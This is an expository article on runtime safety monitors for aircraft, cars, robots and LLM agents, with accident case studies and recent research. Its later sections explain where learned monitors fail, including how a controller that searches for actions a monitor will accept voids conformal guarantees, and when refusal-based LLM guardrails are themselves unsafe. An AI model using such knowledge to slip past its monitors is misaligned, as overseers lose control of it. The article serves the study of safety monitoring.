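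*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a larger safe region where the current bend in the path allows it, and chooses between a slow backup that can recover from more situations and a faster one. In simulation, the learned controller got an average of 44 centimetres from the path before the monitor took over when both backups were available, compared with 41 with only the slow backup and 39 with only the fast one.

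### The same monitor in simulation and on a robot

Jäger and colleagues also moved the same design from the model used in the proof to a real delivery robot, which had to stay within one metre of its path. They introduced faults such as reversed steering to trigger the monitor. According to the proof, predicting the robot's position one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough.

In 4,000 simulated runs under the equations used for the proof, this was true, and the robot never strayed more than 98 centimetres from its path. Later tests used a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and then the robot itself. The table gives the robot's largest distance from its path, which was random in the first row and circular in the others.

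| Test | Predicting 0.05 s ahead | Predicting 0.5 s ahead | Predicting 0.75 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation under the proof's equations | 0.98 m | not tested | not tested |
| Realistic simulation | 3.28 m | 0.81 m | 0.47 m |
| Real robot | 11.44 m | 1.11 m | 0.68 m |

On the real robot, the one-step monitor broke the rule 27 times in 48 interventions. This happened because the equations assumed that the robot could change its speed and rate of turn instantly, whereas a real robot's motors take time to respond and its wheels slip. The proof and the software were not at fault. No number of simulations under the same equations could have exposed the problem.

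The realistic simulator came closer but was also optimistic, suggesting that half a second was enough. On the robot, this held in all 86 interventions with either backup alone. With both backups available, the rule failed in three of 43 interventions, when the monitor switched directly to the faster one. Having both backups had given the learned controller more room in simulation, but it used up a margin that the real robot needed.

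When the monitor predicted 0.75 seconds ahead, there were no violations in 70 interventions. Jäger and colleagues found that figure by trial, so the original proof doesn't cover it. They propose adding slip and motor delay to the model instead. If the interventions were independent, 70 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 4%. In the final test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot along an urban route while the monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path, and the monitor intervened about once per run.

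## The service record of physical monitors and the accidents that tested their assumptions

Fighter aircraft and ordinary cars have routinely used physical monitors for years. Their service records give some idea of how often a monitor's assumptions hold outside a test site, though nobody designed them as experiments. One of the clearest successes is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its main F-16 fleet in 2014.

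### How Auto GCAS works

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, unconscious or concentrating on something else. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Here the unverified controller is the pilot, and the backup is an autopilot that performs one manoeuvre.

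Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. During the flight, satellite positioning and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position and motion. Skoog, the project's manager at NASA, describes the calculation in a 2009 presentation, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The software scans the map ahead of the aircraft, divides the ground into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band. This reduces the three-dimensional terrain to a profile of height against distance. The profile can exaggerate the danger, since it treats a peak off to one side as straight ahead, but it doesn't hide any peak within the scanned area.

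The software also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. The predicted recovery consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity (5 g) and a climb. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust. Edwards Air Force Base, where much of the testing took place, says that the autopilot starts the recovery when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. Auto GCAS therefore simulates its backup during operation instead of computing a safe set in advance.

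The pilot sees converging chevrons on the head-up display and hears a warning before the system takes over. A conscious pilot can pull harder than the autopilot, and the first one it saved did so, reaching 7 g. The pilot can also override the system or switch it off. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

A rough calculation shows that the prediction only has to cover a few seconds. An aircraft flying at 200 m/s in a 30-degree dive, with its wings already level, needs about 2.6 seconds and 135 metres of height to pull out at 5 g. In a 60-degree dive it needs about five seconds and 480 metres. A fixed minimum altitude works badly because one high enough for the steep dive would interrupt many safe shallow ones. Nevertheless, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-22 programme replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude while keeping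 the automatic recovery.

Few monitoring problems are this favourable. The ground doesn't move, engineers can map it beforehand, and the manoeuvre is over in seconds. Other aircraft are harder to avoid. The Air Force Research Laboratory's companion system for mid-air collisions needs nine possible manoeuvres, and the aircraft exchange data by radio to coordinate them. The system then doesn't have to guess what the other pilot will do, but only if the other aircraft carries the same equipment. The ground and air systems can also conflict, because pulling up from the ground may put a jet in the path of another, so the laboratory had to work on combining them.

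### Why it intervenes so late

Before Auto GCAS, engineers had put six warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings could not help an unconscious pilot. They also tended to come too early, so pilots ignored them or turned the systems off.

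The designers of Auto GCAS responded by ranking their requirements. The system must first do no harm, then avoid interfering with the mission, and only then prevent collisions. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, explains that the second requirement covers low-level flying, attacks on ground targets, air combat and close formation. The first requirement means that the system manoeuvres only if there is, in Skoog's words, "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse". It therefore has to check its own data and refrain from manoeuvring when the data look wrong.

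In runtime-monitoring terms, this ranking puts transparency ahead of soundness. A sound monitor would have to intervene whenever it could not rule out a crash, including when its position estimate was doubtful. Auto GCAS does not intervene in such doubtful cases. It accepts that it will miss some impending crashes so that pilots, who can turn it off, will leave it on.

Burns's team based the system's timing on flight tests in which pilots flew towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. The pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds, so the team set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time, which is how much longer the recovery could wait and still succeed. That is enough time for a computer to save the aircraft but too little for a pilot acting alone.

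This leaves at least 0.7 seconds, or 140 metres of flight at 200 m/s, between the point where pilots normally turn away and the point where the monitor acts. The monitor can be both useful and unobtrusive because healthy pilots keep a larger margin than they physically need, so an aircraft that uses up the margin is probably in trouble. If good pilots routinely flew to within a quarter of a second of the limit, the monitor would either annoy them or act too late.

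Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, argue that research on ground-collision avoidance has paid too little attention to needless interventions. Their design uses a control barrier function whose behaviour adapts to flight conditions.

### Test flights and saves

An experimental version had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of development and, according to Skoog, saved its own test aircraft in 1995. Shapiro reports that in the final test programme, which ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Crews simulated each run, then dived at real mountains at angles of up to 90 degrees, sometimes upside down. Over smooth terrain, the plan was to start with at least four seconds of available reaction time and work down to 1.5.

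The testers looked for needless interventions as well as failures. On the last flight they flew so low that an engineer on board could see dirt rising from the desert floor, and the system did not activate, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

If the 1,670 recoveries were independent and typical of service, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.18%. But they were not a random sample, because engineers chose the runs, prepared for them and knew the terrain. The tests are strong evidence that the recovery manoeuvre works, but weaker evidence about rare faults in positioning or maps.

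In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Without it, the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed.

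The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves, covering 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave the same numbers as a minimum in December 2026, when announcing that Israel would install the system.

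Counting an event as a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. That judgment is easier than usual because the system acts so late that a pilot has almost no chance of recovering alone. Still, a few of the pilots may have been about to pull up, or the software may have overestimated the danger.

The counts also lack a denominator. The US Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). That is between two and three a year, against about one save a year since 2014. But the fleet, its missions and its flying hours have changed, and the number of saves doesn't show how many crashes the system failed to prevent. The same gap in the data once delayed the programme. The Air Force halted it in the 1990s, and it recovered only after Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the evidence in 2003.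 He found that the earlier accident study had no denominators and added the flying hours.

The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The service record is too small to confirm this. Even with no failures in service, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a miss rate of about 22%. The 98% figure must therefore come from engineering analysis of past crashes and from the flight tests.

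### Automatic emergency braking in cars

The numbers for automatic emergency braking are much larger. The system monitors the road ahead with radar or cameras and brakes if a collision seems imminent and the driver has not reacted. Like Auto GCAS, it acts late to avoid annoying people, and it is not guaranteed to prevent every crash.

The largest recent analysis comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which US carmakers and the federal government pool their data. Its January 2025 study covered about 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Cars with automatic braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. The reduction was 46% for the 2015–2017 models and 52% for the 2021–2023 models, which suggests that the technology has improved. The version that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people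 outside vehicles by 9%.

The researchers had not assigned cars to drivers at random and did not know how far or where each car had travelled, so they compared two kinds of crash. A car's own front brakes and sensors presumably have little effect on whether it is struck from behind, so the number of such crashes indicates how much the car was exposed to traffic. The researchers tested whether equipped cars had fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, relative to that number, than similar cars without the system. They also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the weather.

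The method would be biased if emergency braking itself made a car more likely to be hit from behind, which it may. In *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash rates per insured vehicle and found that cars with both a warning and automatic braking rear-ended others 50% less often but were rear-ended 20% more often. If the same increase applied to the newer cars, the 49% reduction would really be about 39%. Cicchino also found that a simpler low-speed braking system reduced both kinds of crash, so the size and even the direction of this bias are uncertain.

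Other confounders remain. People who buy cars with safety equipment may drive more carefully, and the equipment often comes with other improvements. Some drivers turn it off, which would make it look less effective than it is. Police reports leave out many minor collisions. Still, two different methods give reductions of roughly half for the most common situation, and only a very large bias would remove the effect.

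Automatic emergency braking depends more on conditions when the hazard is a pedestrian. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), Cicchino found that pedestrian crash risk was about 27% lower overall with the systems, but found no evidence of benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more, or when the car was turning. The braking rule and the brakes are the same in daylight and darkness, so the difference probably lies in how well and how early the sensors can detect a person.

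### One bad sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident investigations give more detail than crash statistics about why an automatic intervention failed. But they are a biased sample, because authorities investigate the worst outcomes and seldom examine the many interventions that went well. The four systems described below were not fully verified monitors. Nobody had proved that they would be safe, so their failures don't refute a safety theorem. The failures do show how assumptions that every such theorem needs can turn out false.

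The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. So Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It could override the pilot, though Boeing had not designed it as a general safety monitor.

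The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) traced the error to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Five months later, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after takeoff, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. According to Ethiopian investigators, the left sensor's reading reached 74.5 degrees while the right sensor's was about 15.

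MCAS responded to its sensor reading as its designers intended, but the reading was wrong. A formal proof of its logic that took the angle of attack as given would not have prevented either accident. Comparing the reading with that of the second sensor would have revealed the problem on both flights.

Boeing also relied on the pilots as a backup, assuming in its safety analysis that they would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and counteract it within seconds. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed. The faulty sensor also set off other warnings, which divided the crews' attention.

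The pilots' task became harder with time. A single MCAS command could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, several times the limit in the original design, and the software could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it. On the Lion Air jet's previous flight, which had the same bad sensor, the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand.

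The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the control column. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which one is right, so switching off is the best it can do. This works because a 737 MAX can fly without MCAS. Software that an aircraft needed continuously would require a third source of information.

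### Delayed braking in Tempe

In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs what the software did in each second before the crash.

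Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 28 metres to stop. The sensors worked, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object, back to vehicle, and later to bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

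The changes of class mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its class and its past movement. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary. A simple record of Herzberg's positions would have shown her walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software repeatedly restarted its prediction without them.

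The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard and the human operator had a chance to take over, because false alarms could cause sudden braking or swerving, which is dangerous in traffic. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (17 m/s).

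By the stopping-distance formula, the car needed about 26 metres to stop when the system first recognised the danger, and it had about 22. Hard braking at that point would not have prevented the collision, but it could have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s, even after the classification errors. This reduction was lost because the system's rule treated hard braking as worthwhile only if it would avoid the collision entirely.

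Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking turned on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. A simpler monitor with a narrower task might have done better than Uber's more sophisticated system, although the simulations come from the manufacturer.

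The operator, who was the last backup, was looking at a phone. The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber for inadequate supervision and risk assessment. Uber and the designers of Auto GCAS both had to limit needless interventions. The Air Force team used flight tests to find a moment when a late recovery would still work. Uber's one-second delay relied on a person being ready to act, and it used up most of the time left before the crash.

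### A pull-over after a collision in San Francisco

Many self-driving cars respond to trouble by pulling over, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, injuring her as it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

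Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The investigators found that the software had detected a collision but misread it as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. If the software had correctly identified a frontal impact with a pedestrian, the car would have stayed where it was.

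The assumption that the backup action would be safe failed because the software chose that action from a wrong description of the scene, which omitted the person under the car. The controls worked as commanded, and the car pulled over at low speed. A rule about speed or distance from other vehicles would have permitted the movement.

Exponent found that one of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the sequence, but the software did not recognise them as a person's. An attentive human driver would have known that something serious had happened and would not have driven on without checking. The information was therefore available in principle, but the car had no component that could interpret it.

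Even the vehicle's stopping when it did was partly luck. The software could have continued the pull-over for up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which it classified as a wheel sensor fault. In fact the wheel was spinning on the woman's leg. A check for an unrelated fault had detected a physical sign of the accident that the software for recognising people had missed.

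Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions. Staying put after any collision that might involve a person is safer in a case like this, but cars will block traffic more often after minor bumps. The company could set that balance more precisely only if the software could tell minor bumps from collisions that involve a person.

### Cars halted by a power cut

Stopping has its own dangers. On December 20, 2025, roughly 130,000 customers in San Francisco lost power, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions, some for long enough to add to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service.

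Waymo published an explanation a few days later. The cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited at junctions for an answer. This is the company's account of its own failure, so it deserves some caution, particularly on how many cars were stuck and for how long.

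Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car on an ordinary day. The assumption that a stopped car could wait safely for help failed because it depended on how many other cars needed help at the same time. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive. The queue grows by ten cars every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, although nothing is wrong with any of them.

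Testing one car at a time would not reveal this, nor would a calculation that treated the cars' requests as independent, because the power cut affected a whole district at once. The stopped cars could also hold up other vehicles, including any needed in an emergency.

A rule against collisions does not cover this, because a fleet of stationary cars satisfies it. Engineers could add a time limit for clearing a junction, but then stopping would no longer satisfy every rule, and the car would need a second backup that could drive through the junction without working traffic lights or outside help. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should reduce requests, but it also leaves more decisions at dark junctions to the software that the requests were meant to check.

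## Experiments with learned monitors that interpret a scene

In the Cruise accident, no rule about speed or distance from other vehicles would have stopped the car, because the danger was a person underneath it. Many everyday rules are also hard to express in terms of physical measurements. "Do not spill" can't be written as a simple formula over measured positions, since whether sweets fall out of an open bag depends on how the bag folds, how full it is and how quickly it moves. "Do not enter the work zone" can be written as a formula only after something has recognised the cones and tape around the zone. A monitor for such a rule has to learn from examples what counts as a failure.

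### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) adapted Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to camera images. Its latent safety filter has three learned parts.

The first is a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions. Its encoder compresses the current images into a list of numbers *z*, called the latent state. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from *z* and a proposed action. The world model learns from recordings of the robot at work.

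The second part is a failure classifier. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and training produces a function ℓ(*z*) that is negative when the latent state resembles a failure. This function replaces the measured gap in the example of the car and the wall.

The third part is the value function, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it does everything it can to avoid one. It should satisfy the same equation as before:

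*V*(*z*) = min{ ℓ(*z*), max over *a* of *V*(*z*′) },

where *z*′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action *a*. In one experiment *z* had 544 numbers, far beyond the six or so variables that a grid can handle. The researchers therefore approximated *V* by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot didn't have to spill thousands of real bags. The same training produces a backup controller that looks for the action with the highest value.

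During operation, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce. If *V* is above a small threshold in that state, the filter allows the action; otherwise, the backup acts.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm showed why the value function is needed as well as the classifier. The arm had to lift a block from between two others, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one sequence, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the blocks had already fallen. The value function was negative from step 14, when they began to tip. The classifier corresponds to the allowed set, and the value function corresponds to the safe set.

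### A robot arm and a bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car for which they could compute the exact safe set. Working from images, the filter labelled about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of safe states as unsafe. They tested the learned backup from 250 starting states in which the exact controller always succeeds, and it kept the car safe in 240 cases.

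They then had a real robot arm try to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled some Skittles. The researchers produced a bad controller by training it on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed.

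This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle each, and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The filter did not worsen the results of a well-trained controller, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it. The samples are small, so four spills in 15 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%.

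The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, neither of which was in its training data. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and held sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the transition model predicted that they would move like a Skittles bag.

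The method has since spread to other machines. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that steered a real Unitree G1 humanoid around a bin.

### Rules given as a picture

A new rule normally requires a new classifier and value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user state the rule during operation by supplying a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as chocolates lying in one corner of a table. The filter compares the current latent state with that of the picture and treats the current state as a failure if their similarity exceeds a threshold. During training, the software picks random images from the recordings as outcomes to avoid, so the value function learns to work with many rules.

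Raw latent states were a poor basis for this comparison. In a simulated car test, a filter that used them directly labelled 48% of unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues added a small network, trained on labelled examples, that makes two latent states similar only when the objects are in similar places. This reduced that share to 8%, compared with 4% for a filter trained on a single fixed rule.

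On a real arm that swept chocolates across a table, AnySafe adapted to different pictures over 30 recorded movements. It also recognised a forbidden region, between two others, that three separate fixed filters all missed. But the labels for this task came from the objects' positions, so the experiment tested a rule closer to "keep out of this area" than to "do not spill". The method also assumes that the user's picture resembles the training images.

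### Where soundness is lost

The induction proof for a physical monitor needs a set of states that obey the rule, a correct model of what happens next, and a backup that keeps the system in the set. In a latent safety filter, the classifier identifies which states obey the rule, the transition model predicts what happens next, and reinforcement learning produces both the set and the backup. Any of these can be wrong, which is why Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation "lacks formal assurances." Even a perfect solution of the equation would guarantee safety only in the world the model has learned.

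An earlier error can make all of these parts unreliable. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The camera images showed the block, but the measurements of the ball's position and speed did not. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

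The encoder of an ordinary world model gave both scenes in each pair almost exactly the same latent state. It had learned to predict the next latent state, which it could do well enough without keeping information about the block. The filter therefore made the same decision in both scenes of every pair. In 484 pairs it blocked the push in both scenes, although the push was safe in one of them. In the other 116 it allowed the push in both scenes, and one of the pushes caused a collision.

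Wan and colleagues' limit on identical readings applies here, even though the camera readings differed. The encoder erased the difference, so no classifier or value function that works from the latent state can recover it, but a second encoder can recover it from the original images.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Researchers can use conformal calibration to bound a learned monitor's miss rate even when nobody can prove the monitor sound. Suppose the monitor gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold. Engineers use the monitor to score *n* unsafe actions that they did not use in training. To limit the miss rate to δ, they set the threshold at the *k*th lowest of these scores, where *k* is δ(*n* + 1) rounded down.

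The proof ranks the score of the next unsafe action among the scores of the *n* examples. If the action comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places. The monitor misses the action only if its score takes one of the lowest *k* places, which has probability at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and so at most δ. Mootz and colleagues had 598 examples and wanted a miss rate of 2%, so they used the 11th lowest score.

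This holds for any scoring method, however bad, because a poor one only causes more safe actions to be refused. It doesn't require a model of the machine, but it does require enough examples of danger. A 2% miss rate takes at least 49 examples. A 0.01% rate, which would keep the risk of missing any of 100 independent violations to about 1%, takes at least 9,999.

The bound is also an average over all the unsafe actions in the sample. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters that differed in where they used the safety labels, and calibrated each of them to 2%:

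| Use of the safety labels | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to train a classifier on the world model's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Also to train the world model | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| To train a separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three met the target, within sampling error, because most hazards were walls, and the ball's position alone was enough to detect them. The first filter still let through about one in seven of the collisions that depended on seeing the block. The separate encoder made fewer errors of both kinds, and the ball reached as many goals with it as with no filter. These results come from one simulated maze.

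The ranking argument depends above all on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new case would be equally likely in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this, but the cases a working robot meets may not. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and leave extending the bound to a planner's actions, which are chosen because the planner expects them to reach a goal, for future work. A controller that searches for actions the monitor will accept violates the assumption directly. Unlike soundness, which holds whatever the controller proposes, a conformal guarantee holds only while the controller keeps proposing the same mix of actions.

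Engineers also need to check which part of the system the guarantee covers. In AnySafe, calibration ensures that the similarity measure recognises a stated share of failures. However, the filter decides using the value function, which can have its own errors. Agrawal and colleagues assume these errors are small.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor could reduce these risks by recognising when its inputs are unlike its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, and handing control to the backup. The basic obstacle is that training examples do not show where unfamiliar cases will lie, so two possible worlds can supply the same training data yet require opposite answers about the same new input.

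Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, used the theory of probably approximately correct learning to study when a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs. In that theory, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, comes close to the best achievable error with high probability. They found a condition that any learnable detection problem must meet, and proved that learning is impossible in several settings that don't meet it. No method can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs in every setting, but they add that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

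Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. This definition, non-uniform learnability, lets the amount of data needed depend on the case, whereas uniform learnability requires one amount that is enough for every case the theory covers. The result helps explain why detectors often work, but engineers who don't know which case they face can't use it to tell when they have collected enough data.

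A common way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train several copies of a prediction network and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested UNISafe, a filter of this kind, on a simulated car. One area of the floor made the car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all been trained on the same data and their predictions still agreed, so the disagreement score stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal call such networks "confidently wrong". In a simulated robot-arm task, UNISafe flagged too many states as unfamiliar. It had the fewest failures after the researchers altered the conditions, but the arm often stalled.

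Cao and Bansal's filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one the encoder produces from the next image. As recent prediction errors grow, the filter considers a wider range of possible next states and bases its decision on the worst of them. They tested four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images were out of date, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others.

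This method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, and Cao and Bansal say that it gives no formal safety guarantee. It does guarantee a limit on how often prediction errors fall outside the assumed range. With the settings used on the arm, there is a 75% probability that this happens in at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run continues. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which the filter can violate if its recovery actions lead to situations missing from the calibration data.

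### Recovery and refusal in language-model agents

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied the same approach to LLM agents. Most guardrails for these agents classify a proposed output and block it if it seems unsafe. Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing to act can also be unsafe. If a self-driving car is approaching an obstacle at high speed, an agent that refuses to steer can cause a crash.

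The ReGuard guardrail is a small language model that reads a text description of the scene. Reinforcement learning trains it to estimate the value function and to propose a safer action when the value is too low. The failure signal comes from outcomes measured in a simulator, such as the distance to an obstacle, not from human judgments about the text.

In the driving test, ReGuard steered a simulated car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guardrail with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and with no training for the task, succeeded in 39.5%. As a monitor, however, ReGuard overestimated its own ability to recover, missing 44% of the actions from which its recovery would fail.

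The researchers also trained a flag-and-block guardrail modelled on LlamaGuard, a widely used output classifier. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, whereas a real car would have kept moving. It did not increase the number of runs that reached the goal. Adding a separate recovery controller barely helped, because recovery depends on the safe set and the classifier had learned only the allowed set. It flagged only actions that would cause a collision at the next step, when it was often too late to steer away.

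In an online shop, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o without special training, while the small model it was built on succeeded from five. Eight carts are too few to rank these systems. Ordinary software could also check the cart total before allowing a purchase, but ReGuard chooses which items to remove as well.

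Pandya and colleagues note that the method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Distances and prices are easy to simulate. But a simulator for a rule such as "do not reveal private data" would have to recognise violations, which is the problem the monitor was meant to solve.

### Vision-language models as hazard monitors

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, seems to avoid the need for all this training, because engineers can describe the hazard in words and ask the model whether the scene is safe. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, using 34,912 recorded frames from robots moving among people and obstacles. They asked three open models to label each situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and varied the number of earlier frames and the sensor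 data the models received, for a total of 96 configurations.

No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames, or about 15 of 1,419. With 32 frames of video and no other data, the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL, recognised none of the unsafe frames and 31% of the potentially unsafe ones. It raised a false alarm on 8% of the safe frames. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 72% for a program that always answers "safe".

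These figures probably understate what such monitors can do. The models may have labelled some of the unsafe frames "potentially unsafe", which would still have served as a warning. The researchers based the correct labels mostly on distance thresholds, such as half a metre from a pedestrian, and did not give the models these thresholds. A laser scanner can apply such a threshold directly, so the test provides little evidence about hazards that only a model of this kind could recognise. All three models were also small, with seven to eight billion parameters, and were not trained for the task. Still, the results rule out using these models in this way as the only monitor on a robot.

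The models' stated confidence was also unreliable. Qwen2.5-VL tended to be more confident when it was right, but InternVL was more confident when it was wrong in many configurations.

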